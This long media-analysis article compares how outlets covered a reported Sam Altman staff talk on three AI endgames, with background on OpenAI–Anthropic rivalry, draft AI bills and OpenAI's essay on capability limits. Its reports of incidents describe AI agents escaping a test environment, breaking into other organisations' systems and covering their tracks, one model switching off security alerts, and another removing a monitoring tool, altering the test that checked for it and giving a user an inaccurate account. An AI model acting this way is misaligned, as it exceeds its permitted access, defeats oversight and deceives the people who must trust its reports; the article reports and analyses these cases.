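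龙's version keeps the figure of speech. The winner deprives the others of computing resources, and "melting", in quotation marks, restates this more vividly. The Chinese verb, *ronghui* (熔毁), is a little more violent than the English one, since it also describes the meltdown of a nuclear reactor's core and ends in the character for "destroy". But the sentence has already made clear that the winner does this with money, and the summary above the article refers to a single company monopolising computing power.

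The News International wrote that the winner uses its economic power to melt everyone else's GPUs "and starve rivals of hardware resources". The "and" makes one action sound like two, so a reader might imagine a company that destroys its rivals' chips and then stops them from buying more. The writer probably meant the second phrase to explain the first.

新智元 has both the least accurate retelling and the plainest explanation of how Altman's version differs from Yudkowsky's. In its opening lines, a company uses its earnings to melt everybody's GPUs. The headline's mistaken "whole world" happens to match Yudkowsky's original, in which the nanomachines burn every GPU there is. Much further down, after a long passage of corporate history, 新智元 wrote that nanomachines did the work in Yudkowsky's version and money does it in Altman's.

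Handley's article comes closest to a claim about sabotage, though he never writes that Altman was talking about an attack. He calls the melting an especially striking image that Altman used to describe the winner's superiority, but his account of this path never mentions money. He says only that the winner has technology so advanced that nobody can catch up, and enough power to make its rivals' GPUs melt. Without the economic step, readers can most easily connect those two statements by supposing that the winner's AI attacks other companies' hardware. Handley also discusses AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, which makes an attack easier to imagine.

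The two readings call for different responses from governments. Destroying a competitor's chips is already a crime almost everywhere. Outbidding competitors for chips or setting prices too low for them to match is usually legal, at least until a competition authority decides otherwise. A reader who pictures sabotage may think better security is the answer, but Altman's scenario could unfold without a break-in.

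Handley also changed the path by putting most of his emphasis on recursive self-improvement. One subheading says that the scenario Altman considers terrible is already showing its first signs, by which Handley means that researchers are using AI tools to speed up their own work. Altman had described this in June 2025. It suggests that the starting point of the Eliezer plan may be getting closer, but does little to show whether the winner would then cut off everyone else, and Altman reportedly objected to that concentration of power. OpenAI is itself pursuing AI that can improve AI, as 新智元 also pointed out, so Altman can hardly have meant that the pursuit was terrible.

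### Two smaller disagreements

龙's article gives two accounts of what Altman meant by the name "Eliezer plan". In the body, people with knowledge of the matter say some employees took it as a veiled criticism of Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to several of that company's central figures. In the summary at the top, this inference becomes a hint by Altman himself that the plan was connected to Anthropic. 新智元 still presented the connection as an inference.

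The other disagreement concerns Altman's deadline of about a year for choosing a path. Handley attaches a similar period to OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public, which he says the conversation also covered. He reports that the company might postpone the sale if recursive self-improvement came first, to keep the flexibility of a private company. 龙 mentions the share sale only as something that OpenAI and Anthropic are both hurrying towards. The source report may include both timetables, with each writer choosing one, or Handley may have taken the share sale from other reporting. The possible postponement would be worth confirming, because it would mean that OpenAI was making financial plans around the possibility that recursive self-improvement, which sets off the Eliezer plan, could arrive within about a year.

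## The rivalry and safety troubles that outlets kept or left out

Altman gave his talk at a difficult time for OpenAI. In July, its AI agents had attacked another company's systems. At the start of October, it announced that it had dismissed three researchers. Its closest competitor was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

The source report probably covered much of this. After describing the three paths, 龙 and 虎嗅网 both give similar background, including the objections that the heads of Meta and Nvidia raised to new AI rules. The Information also lists both companies among its topic labels.

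### "Cannot afford to lose ground"

Altman's remark about competitors most deserves coverage, because he made it in the talk itself. 龙 and 虎嗅网 both place it directly after his point that the first two paths need large-scale coordination, and 虎嗅网 names Anthropic as one of the competitors.

The News International reports that OpenAI "cannot afford to lose ground to competitors" but leaves out the point about coordination. Its sentence begins with "But" and follows Altman's rejection of the Eliezer plan, so he seems to be qualifying his dislike of monopoly. In the Chinese versions, he is explaining why OpenAI won't slow down alone. That reading is more sympathetic and probably more accurate, since two writers give it.

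虎嗅网 centres its article on the remark. It argues that a company must keep competing for superintelligence today to develop it safely later, because a company that falls behind loses the users, investors and computing power that safety research depends on. This reasoning is 虎嗅网's, but it follows from what Altman reportedly said, and every other leading laboratory could use the same argument.

A month earlier, Altman had sounded different in public. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports his view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. The two statements are compatible if he meant that OpenAI would slow down only alongside others, or only for a serious danger. Even so, readers who see only one statement will get a very different impression of him from those who see only the other.

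### The supposed dig at Anthropic

龙 has a separate heading on whether the Eliezer plan hints at Anthropic, but only one sentence under it addresses the question. In that sentence, 龙 reports that some employees heard veiled criticism because of Yudkowsky's ties to the company. The rest of the passage covers Anthropic's own policy proposals and their opponents.

The evidence for this reading is thin. 新智元 attributes it to one person, and the Chinese phrase 龙 uses for the source could mean one person or several. Neither writer explains the connections, though some exist. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, used to work at the research institute Yudkowsky founded. But Yudkowsky wants Anthropic to stop building superintelligence as much as he wants OpenAI to stop.

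Altman had other reasons to say what he did. Yudkowsky is the obvious person to name when describing the idea of destroying GPUs, and Altman was already criticising concentrated power. According to a Wallstreetcn headline of 14 September, linked from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, he named loss of control and monopoly as the worst outcomes for AI. The employees may have read his tone correctly, but nothing published so far shows that he intended that tone.

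新智元 says more about the rivalry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was OpenAI's vice president of research until he left with a group of colleagues at the end of 2020. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it offered Amodei the job and suggested merging the two companies, according to Reuters. He declined both. At a summit in India in February 2026, the prime minister, Narendra Modi, had the business leaders on stage raise their hands together. Most joined hands, but Altman and Amodei, standing side by side, each raised a separate fist.

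Some of this is gossip, but it helps a reader judge the Demis plan, which would require these two men to combine their companies' research.

### Two companies preparing to sell shares

ThePrint reported that OpenAI had already filed preliminary paperwork to go public, following Anthropic and SpaceX. 新智元 relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to list in mid-November at a target valuation of $2 trillion. OpenAI was trying to finish a funding round of about $30 billion before then, at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. Investors saw this as an attempt to secure money that might otherwise go to Anthropic. OpenAI also accused Anthropic of inflating its revenue by counting the full value of contracts sold through cloud providers, and Anthropic replied that it followed standard practice.

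龙 writes that both companies were speeding up their plans to go public. That is doubtful for OpenAI. 龙's page links to a story of 30 September in which Altman says there is no timetable, and Folha de S.Paulo's *OpenAI demite três funcionários por manuseio incorreto de informações sensíveis* (2026) links to a story in which he says the company will wait until it has overcome its safety concerns. 虎嗅网 writes that both companies were actively preparing to go public, which fits these statements better. It adds that shareholders' expectations would make it harder for either company to slow down alone.

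### Break-ins and dismissals

In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) lists what followed, including a security firm's finding that OpenAI agents had covered their tracks after entering government websites without permission. 龙 adds that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta had also broken into or damaged systems, in some cases when the model "knew" it should not.

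新智元 presents these incidents as the reason Altman discussed endgames. This is plausible, since OpenAI was then rushing to build safeguards for its next major model, but no other retelling reports him giving that reason.

虎嗅网 chose newer examples, from a report OpenAI published on 20 October, the day after the source report came out. On 3 October, a model told not to send Slack messages applied the instruction to security alerts too and switched them off. Three days later, another model removed a monitoring tool, altered the test that checked for it, and then gave a user an inaccurate account of what it had done. OpenAI rated neither incident at its highest severity level and had no satisfactory explanation for them. 虎嗅网 tells readers that the report and the talk are separate events, a clarification that would have improved 新智元's coverage.

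Most retellings did not have room to explain the dismissals fully. OpenAI announced on 1 October that it had parted with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information", partly in work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. It did not name them, but The Wall Street Journal identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had all been posting about the dangers of AI. Korbak had written on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. He had also described himself as a contact for METR, a research institute investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Folha de S.Paulo.

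Those details raise the suspicion that OpenAI was punishing critics, but an outsider can't settle the matter without knowing what the researchers shared. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on confidential information, and CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that the company's investigation found a pattern of misconduct. 龙 gives OpenAI's stated reason and reports that some employees privately doubted the company's commitment to safety afterwards. It also describes all three as safety researchers, while the Journal and Bloomberg were sure that at least two were.

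### The standards body and the task force

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning a joint institution, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, though it would be far smaller than the one in the Demis plan. In September, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they first wanted federal oversight. The authority would be modeled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, like the body Hassabis had been promoting. Under his July proposal, companies would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release.

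According to 李, the authority would support outside testing, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its planners disagreed about whether it should test models itself, since a centre in the US Commerce Department already does some testing. The White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but dropped it after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected. It then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

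In late September, executives from six companies, including OpenAI, signed a voluntary safety pledge with President Trump. The News International reports that a White House task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, had just adopted its charter and would set up procedures for reporting break-ins and rogue models. The task force is probably what The Information's summary calls the administration's first system for "policing" developers, though that word would overstate its role.

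### What each outlet kept

| Background | Retellings that include it |
|---|---|
| Competition remark | 龙, 虎嗅网, The News International |
| Reading of the Eliezer plan as a dig at Anthropic | 龙 (under its own heading), 新智元 |
| Stock-market listings | 龙, 虎嗅网, 新智元, Handley (OpenAI's only) |
| Incidents involving models | 龙, 新智元, 虎嗅网, Handley, The News International (in half a sentence) |
| Dismissal of three researchers | 龙 |
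| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | 龙, 虎嗅网 |
| White House task force | The News International, 龙 (as a new system of regulation, without details) |

龙 covers all seven items in an article much shorter than 虎嗅网's, mostly by giving each a sentence or two. Semana uses none of them when it introduces the talk and explains the agency proposal. The only context it gives there is Altman's view that the industry must find a way to advance without losing control of the technology, which makes him sound like an observer advising the industry.

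### The September leak

News outlets had handled the September leak differently. Bloomberg reported then that Altman had told staff OpenAI might slow down alongside other laboratories, though he accepted that some of those laboratories might refuse. Other outlets retold Bloomberg's report much as they retold The Information's in October.

The retellings gave plenty of space to the background, which fills two of the three sections in *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*, from India's Free Press Journal. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for companies to coordinate a slowdown. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 150 million views. OpenAI had also asked members of Congress whether an agreed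 slowdown would break antitrust law. Neither 龙 nor The News International mentioned that question in October, though it bears directly on the Demis plan.

The Spanish-language article *OpenAI estudia frenar sus sistemas de inteligencia artificial más avanzados* (Valbuena Larrota, 2026) presented a safety incident in its headline as the event that led OpenAI to consider a slowdown. It also reported that Altman had discussed the pace of AI with White House officials in July.

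Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of news being reported. When a company says it may slow down, readers want to know why, and the incidents and resignations explain it. Readers can understand three possible futures for AI without that background, so an editor can cut it and still have a complete article.

In its September coverage, Free Press Journal explained the safety fears but did not mention the plans to sell shares, so OpenAI came across mainly as a worried company hoping others would join it. The October remark about competitors makes that picture less flattering, though by then OpenAI had slowed some model development and paused some training without waiting for an agreement.

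### How the background changes the talk

The background lets readers see what each of Altman's three options would mean for OpenAI. Without it, he seems to be simply choosing the most reasonable one. An international agency would bind OpenAI's competitors as well as OpenAI, and would leave it free to sell products and, eventually, shares. A merger could end OpenAI's independence. The Eliezer plan would be a disaster for OpenAI if Anthropic got there first. Altman's reported preferences match his company's interests quite closely. Zuckerberg and Huang would add that heavy regulation tends to protect companies that are already ahead.

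This background gives readers a reason to examine Altman's argument, but it doesn't show that he was insincere or that the argument is wrong. He called for an international agency in 2023, long before the contest over listings, and many people with no stake in OpenAI would also prefer an inspectorate to a monopoly.

A short article also has good reason to leave out most of this background. The News International's article has fewer than 400 words. A fair account of the dismissals alone would have to include OpenAI's explanation, the researchers' public views and a warning that nobody has established a link between them. Squeezing all this into one clause may do more harm than omitting it. Background can also suggest causes that no one has reported, as 新智元's explanation for the timing of the talk does.

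The News International was right to keep the competition remark, which comes from Altman and takes only one sentence to report. Its decision to include the task force is harder to defend, because the article cites an American government body as evidence that "the international community" wants regulation. The paper could have used those few lines to tell readers that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares.

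## Reactions from AI-risk researchers and rival labs

Hardly anyone outside OpenAI seems to have responded publicly to the talk itself. Searches found no reply from Yudkowsky, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz or Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. The searches did not separately cover Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk or Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so one of them may have commented. The only reaction that journalists reported came from some OpenAI employees, who took the name "Eliezer plan" as a dig at Anthropic.

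Both publications had other news to cover. Transformer's issue of 23 October, *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of* by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), led with two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Details leaked before the fixes came out, and government websites and the Internet Archive went offline for repairs. *AI #192*, the 29 October round-up by Mowshowitz (2026), has 38 sections, and no heading refers to the talk. He would more likely have covered it a week earlier, when it was new.

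The source report was behind a paywall, and its three ideas were already familiar to people who follow AI safety, so the lack of reaction is not evidence of agreement. Yudkowsky had also disavowed the idea of literally burning GPUs in 2022, so his silence about Altman's version does not suggest that he endorses it.

The fullest retellings had no fresh reactions, so they used positions that people had taken on other occasions. 龙 mentions a bill drafted by Anthropic and the objections of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. 虎嗅网 mentions the same bill and objections, along with Yudkowsky's 2022 text and a new Anthropic policy document. Neither quotes an outsider commenting on what Altman told his staff. 龙 introduces the two executives with "meanwhile" and says they oppose "this kind of regulation", so a reader could easily think they were answering Altman.

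### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico revealed Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on Friday 16 October, at the end of the week in which Altman probably gave his talk. According to a Bot Mutiny blog post summarising the story, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it had been promoting the underlying proposals since June. The bill therefore can't be a reply to Altman.

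The bill would let the US government block the release or use of a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine each laboratory and its frontier models, at least twice a year according to 龙. They would have to report any imminent risk they found within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Laboratories could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

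The accounts disagree about who could block a model. 龙 and 虎嗅网 give that power to the Commerce Department. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) gives it to a judge in Washington, DC. In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, Neely (2026) also writes that the department would ask a judge for an order. The judge version is probably right, because it is more specific and the bill's critics also argued about what a court could do.

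In the two Chinese retellings, the power also covers training models, while CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) mentions only release and use. The difference matters because a company could keep building a dangerous model in private if the government could act only on release or use, though using the model internally might still count as use. Neely, an adviser on AI governance in Sydney, wrote on 23 October that the full text was still unpublished, so outsiders could not check.

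Small changes in wording also altered the threshold. The summary of Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, describes the government acting on a risk of "killing or injuring" more than 50 people. It omits "seriously" before "injuring", a change that would let the government step in far more often.

The coverage differs most on the bill's apparent purpose. 龙 and 虎嗅网 present it as giving the government a power to intervene, while English-language headlines stress how rarely anyone could use that power. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in* both use "only" to emphasize the limit.

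Some AI safety campaigners thought the bill would take power away. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who has worked on state AI laws, said reading it made him "viscerally angry". In posts that Hashim and colleagues reprinted, he argued that the bill would probably make it harder than under existing law for a court to block or restrict frontier model development. If he is right, the Chinese retellings described roughly the opposite of what the bill would do.

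Responding for Anthropic's federal affairs team, Anthony Cimino accepted that people had raised "valid questions" about whether the proposal took enough account of the summer's break-ins by AI agents, and said the company was still strengthening it. By 20 October Anthropic had promised a revision, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. 虎嗅网, publishing a day later, told readers that the thresholds were controversial and that the bill was only a draft.

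OpenAI, meanwhile, was suggesting amendments to strengthen SB 53, the California safety law whose language Anthropic's thresholds mirror. So for a few days OpenAI looked friendlier to regulation than Anthropic, which Altman's employees thought he was criticising.

### Rules about speed

The bill deals with a model that is close to causing a disaster. Altman's complaint about the lack of a "speed limit" was about the pace of research, an earlier concern that Anthropic had also been discussing. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Anthropic called in June for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development and gave recursive self-improvement as a reason.

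On 19 October, the day the source report appeared, Anthropic updated its Frontier Safety Roadmap. 虎嗅网 reports two new commitments. By 15 December 2026 the company would propose a policy on outside evaluators working inside laboratories, covering what they may see and how to protect their independence. By 15 January 2027 it would either publish a policy framework on the speed of AI research or explain why it had decided not to. Anthropic reasoned that existing safeguards mostly aim to stop companies from deploying dangerous systems, and that once AI does much of the research, its abilities could grow faster than safety work and public institutions can adapt.

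虎嗅网 calls this almost a direct echo of Altman's talk. Both address the same problem, but Anthropic is unlikely to have written a policy roadmap in response to an article published the same day. The commitment is also weaker than it sounds, since a letter explaining why no framework is coming would fulfil it. 虎嗅网 also notes that Anthropic did not say it would stop training its next model.

Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* on 3 December that Amodei had published a second essay on pacing the frontier, which lists five elements he thinks AI legislation needs and describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own.

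OpenAI and Anthropic had made a similar case to the same audience. *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold* (Linford, 2026), a newsletter of 14 October, relays reports that both companies told British lawmakers voluntary pledges were not enough. Reuters reported at about the same time that both had sought control over what their outside evaluators could publish. A company can sincerely want both binding rules and that control, but an international agency would have to refuse it the control to be of much use.

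The table sets these positions, together with those of Yudkowsky and the two executives, beside Altman's three paths.

| Position | Date | Nearest path | How it differs from Altman's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked 16 October 2026 | Agency proposal | One country, with a high bar for stopping a model |
| Anthropic's roadmap | 19 October 2026 | Agency proposal | Covers the speed of research, with no rules written yet |
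| OpenAI's and Anthropic's evidence to British lawmakers | Reported by 14 October 2026 | Agency proposal | Binding rules in one country |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | September 2025 | Agency proposal | Bans superintelligence instead of setting standards for it |
| Zuckerberg and Huang's objection | Undated in the retellings | Against the agency proposal | Rejects heavy regulation as unfair to newcomers |

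Nearly all of these reactions are arguments about the agency proposal or a national version of it. None supports a merger of the leading companies or a single winner.

### Objections to an agency

Zuckerberg and Huang object that such rules would burden new developers most. 龙 uses the term "regulatory capture", which usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. 虎嗅网 says the rules would place new burdens on entrants and make the leading companies' position more secure. Neither article quotes either man or says when or where they made the argument. Their opposition is better supported than the argument attributed to them, since the White House reportedly dropped its draft order for a regulator after they objected.

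The argument has some merit. Two independent assessments a year might cost a small laboratory nearly as much as a large one, and the large one can spread the cost over far more customers. Companies that help write a law can also shape it to suit themselves. Neely says of Anthropic's bill that regulated companies tend to set requirements they can meet. He still credits Anthropic with proposing a test that a court could enforce, which he considers far more useful than a page of voluntary principles.

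The usual reply to the objection that an agency would hurt newcomers is to exempt companies below a threshold. Altman's 2023 post included one, and Anthropic's bill covers frontier models. A threshold protects a start-up building a medical chatbot, but not one that hopes to catch OpenAI, since it would have to cross the threshold to compete. Even so, an agency leaves newcomers better off than Altman's other two paths, which would leave them either outside a merged giant or without chips. Meta and Nvidia, which raise the objection, also have interests of their own. Meta is already an established competitor, and Nvidia sells GPUs to nearly every company in the race.

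People worried about extinction object instead that an agency might act too late. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res [Soares] and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the first anniversary of the book of that name, describes how slowly the facts about OpenAI's agents emerged. According to the post, the agents began breaking loose inside the company in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI came "kinda-sorta clean" only at the end of July, and the public learned in August that things were much worse than the first announcements had implied.

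A regulator relying on what companies chose to disclose would have been months behind. Evaluators who visited twice a year might not have done much better, because under Anthropic's bill the 72 hours start only when an assessment ends. Inspectors based permanently in each laboratory could have noticed sooner, and Anthropic's roadmap seems to be moving in that direction. With OpenAI's October incidents in mind, 虎嗅网 adds that an AI agent might remove the safeguards days after an inspector had approved the system. Nuclear inspectors have to watch for people hiding material, but they don't face the added risk that the material will alter their inspection software.

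Yudkowsky objects to more than the timing. He doesn't think anyone knows how to make superintelligence safe, and if he is right, an agency has no adequate standard to enforce. A defender of the agency could answer that it would refuse permission until a developer had shown its system to be safe. That is a good answer, but the resulting policy would be close to the ban Yudkowsky wants.

Much therefore depends on who has to prove what. Anthropic's draft would let a company proceed unless somebody shows an imminent risk of catastrophe, while Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would let nobody proceed at all. Altman reportedly did not tell his employees where his agency would stand between the two. Neely expects Anthropic's bill to be "won or lost" on details such as the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent", and the same would presumably be true of an international agreement.

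### Objections to a merger and to a single winner

虎嗅网 makes the best case against the Demis plan. It asks who would lead the merged laboratory, and doubts that either OpenAI or Google would accept the other in charge. Each company's models, data, shareholders and government contacts are tied to its own business, which makes a merger much harder than getting universities to share a project. Even if the companies stopped competing in the market, the struggle for power would continue inside the merged laboratory.

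Some of this can be answered. A struggle inside one institution could be bitter, but neither side could win it by rushing out a model first. 虎嗅网 itself accepts that pooling the work might avoid duplicated spending and leave more for safety research.

Labs that stay outside the merged body are a harder problem. If Meta or a Chinese lab declined to join, the merged body would still have a competitor to race, so it would also need an agreement that bound outsiders. The inspectorate that Hassabis wanted alongside his CERN would deal with this if it had enforcement powers. Altman presented the Demis plan and the agency proposal as alternatives, but the first probably can't work without much of the second.

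虎嗅网 responds to the Eliezer plan by asking who could supervise a company that decides whether anyone else may do research, even if the company says it is acting for safety. The best reply, though grim, is that if governments and companies fail to coordinate, some developer will reach recursive self-improvement first anyway, and it should be a careful one.

No laboratory defends the plan in public, but Calvin suspects that Anthropic is acting on the first half of it. In the exchange with Cimino, he said the company might be a very large business that exists to enrich its employees and investors, or the safety organisation its co-founders described in 2023, whose job was to "sound the alarm" if safety techniques could not prevent a catastrophe. Or it might mainly want to create superhuman AI "before anyone else". He thought many of its notable actions over the past year fitted this third view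 best.

Calvin was writing about the bill and did not accuse Anthropic of planning to cut off anyone's chips. Still, his criticism supports the employees' reading of Altman's remark better than Yudkowsky's personal ties to Anthropic do. But the criticism doesn't work well as a dig at one rival, because OpenAI is also trying to get there first.

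## What Altman and OpenAI said publicly afterwards

In the seven weeks after the source report, Altman gave a long interview, signed an essay about superintelligence and appeared on a second podcast. Nobody has published the talk itself, so these statements are the best available check on the coverage. He does not seem to have mentioned the talk, the leak or the three paths in any of them, so they can show whether he holds the opinions that two unnamed people attributed to him, but not whether he expressed them to his staff.

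### A trillion AIs or one

John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, released his interview with Altman on 29 October, ten days after the source report. The episode page, Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), divides the conversation into eleven chapters on subjects such as the flaws in PHP, agent swarms and the price of computing. Neither the chapter titles nor the episode summary mentions the three paths. *OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future* (Parekh, 2026), the fullest written account of the argument, doesn't mention them either. If Altman mentioned the talk at all, it was probably in passing.

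Altman told Collison that he would rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion. This point was different from the October headlines about one dominant company, although the episode's title could easily be mistaken for a follow-up to them. According to Parekh, Altman reasoned that society is remarkably robust, for all its flaws, because many people collaborate and keep one another in check. He had once worried that AI would instead lead to one centralised mind. He now finds teams of AI agents that check and compete with each other more promising, and says OpenAI will push for them.

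His argument is about how many AIs there are, not how many companies own them. One company could run all trillion, as the winner of the Eliezer plan presumably would. The same reasoning extends to owners, because a trillion agents from one maker may share its mistakes and serve its interests, making them poor checks on each other. Altman does not seem to have made that point to Collison, so the interview is consistent with his reported dislike of the Eliezer plan but does not confirm it.

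He has also praised agents for qualities that help with a mathematical proof but would make them worse at the job of checking each other. In December, on the venture capital firm a16z's podcast, he said that ten thousand agents can work on a problem without a leader, don't care who gets the credit and drop an idea as soon as they find a better one. This wording comes from a Chinese translation by AGI 2050, an account on the news portal ifeng.

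Altman was more candid with Collison about the industry's public image. In the Cheeky Pint transcript, he said AI companies have not explained well why "all of the potential downside of this technology is worth it". He said people hear that AI may cure cancer someday, and also that they will have no job and no control over their own future.

### The proposal in the November essay

Control became Altman's main theme that autumn. The headline of Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026), published on 4 November, included a close version of the title of the essay he would sign at the end of the month. On 18 November he told The New York Times that he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agreed it would be a "terrible idea" to hand control to AI. They differed on the risks and the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control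 as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Twelve days later the two men published the essay together. Their disagreement may partly explain why the essay is much clearer about its aim than about how to achieve it.

Altman, Brockman and OpenAI jointly signed the essay *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. They look at AI development from three points of view, which they call commercial, national and human. From the commercial one, they write, competition drives progress, gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". From the national one, countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Both are reasons to keep building, so the case for limits has to come from the human one. They make that case in their opening lines, arguing that people must keep their freedom, agency and control over their future.

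They then propose two principles. The first would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, though developers could raise the limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

The limits would apply even to an AI that behaves well. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the essay's argument that a perfectly aligned AI, one with exactly the aims its makers intended, might still be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Altman had gone less far in his interview with Collison. He said that sealed test environments work up to a point and that monitoring a model, including its internal activity, works further, but that developers would eventually need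 real confidence that their models wanted people to stay in control. In the essay, even that confidence is not enough. However, Altman's word "slightly" in the interview had already implied a limit.

To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can still reliably monitor what its model is doing. OpenAI suggests measuring the model's capability by perplexity, its "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other tests. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had argued for this measure on 22 November.

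Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each position in a passage, the model gives every possible next word a probability. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. A model that gave each of those words a one-in-four chance would score 4. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so an upper limit on intelligence would be a lower limit on perplexity.

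Developers already calculate perplexity, but it would be awkward to put in a rule. Scores depend on the text and on how a model divides it into pieces, so they are hard to compare between laboratories. Faisal reports that Pachocki acknowledges this problem, and also that perplexity misses the gains a model makes by reasoning at length before it answers. It would presumably also miss the gains from agent swarms, since ten thousand copies of a model have the same perplexity as one. OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

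It is also not obvious how to convert a perplexity score into a distance from human intelligence. For years, language models have been better than people at guessing the next word, even when they were plainly worse at almost everything else.

Altman and Brockman also argue in the essay that careful companies need shared standards so that less careful ones don't leave them behind. As evidence they cite OpenAI's decision in September to pause training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". This argument is the best public support for any of the reported October remarks. Altman had told employees that OpenAI must not lose ground, and the essay uses the same worry to argue for rules.

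### Who would set and enforce the limits

Altman and Brockman want the leading laboratories to agree on the limits, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't say where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they give no procedure for deciding. OpenAI admitted in 2023 that it did not yet know how to design a democratic process for people around the world to decide such things.

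The table follows the question through OpenAI's statements of that autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Who would set the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | OpenAI's proposal for AI standards | Countries, with complementary national and international standards and the United States in the lead |
| September | Altman's speech to the UN Security Council | Countries |
| Mid-October | Talk to employees, as reported | An international agency, in the option he appeared to prefer |
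| 22 November | Pachocki's essay | Laboratories, by agreement |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman's essay | Laboratories, by agreement |
| 6 December | Altman on the a16z podcast | Governments or laboratories, depending on the outlet |

The first entry, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, also asked for common measurements and common rules for reporting incidents. Governments have a smaller part in the November essays than in the September statements. The audience may explain some of this, since a speech to the Security Council will be about countries. An agreement between laboratories might need a government anyway, because it could raise the antitrust question OpenAI put to members of Congress in September.

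Press accounts of the December podcast disagree on this point. Sanders (2026) reports in Newsweek, in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, that Altman called on governments to limit how intelligent models may become relative to people. Stanciuc (2026) writes in The Next Web, in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, that Altman wants laboratories to agree on common limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

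In the Newsweek quotation, Altman said he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong if developers started full recursive self-improvement, and that there should be limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go", but he did not say who would decide this. In AGI 2050's translation and another by APPSO, also on ifeng, he says that governments will take the lead on AI research into cryptography, but he calls this a special case because national security is involved. Sanders may have applied that answer more widely than Altman intended, or Altman may have said the same about AI in general later in the conversation.

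### The essay beside the three paths

The essay is closest to the agency proposal. Altman and Brockman keep the common standards and the duty to prove that safeguards work, but leave out the agency, its inspectors and the governments that would have to create it. The essay does not campaign for an IAEA for AI, as some readers of the October coverage may have expected. Altman's reported preference for an agency remains believable, but the essay adds little evidence for it.

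The thresholds also work more like a series of gates than like the speed limit Altman had complained was missing. A company could pass several in a month if its safeguards kept up with its models, or wait for years if they lagged. The annual cap in the 2023 post would have slowed every company. Altman's phrase on the December podcast, "how fast and how far", would require both kinds of limit.

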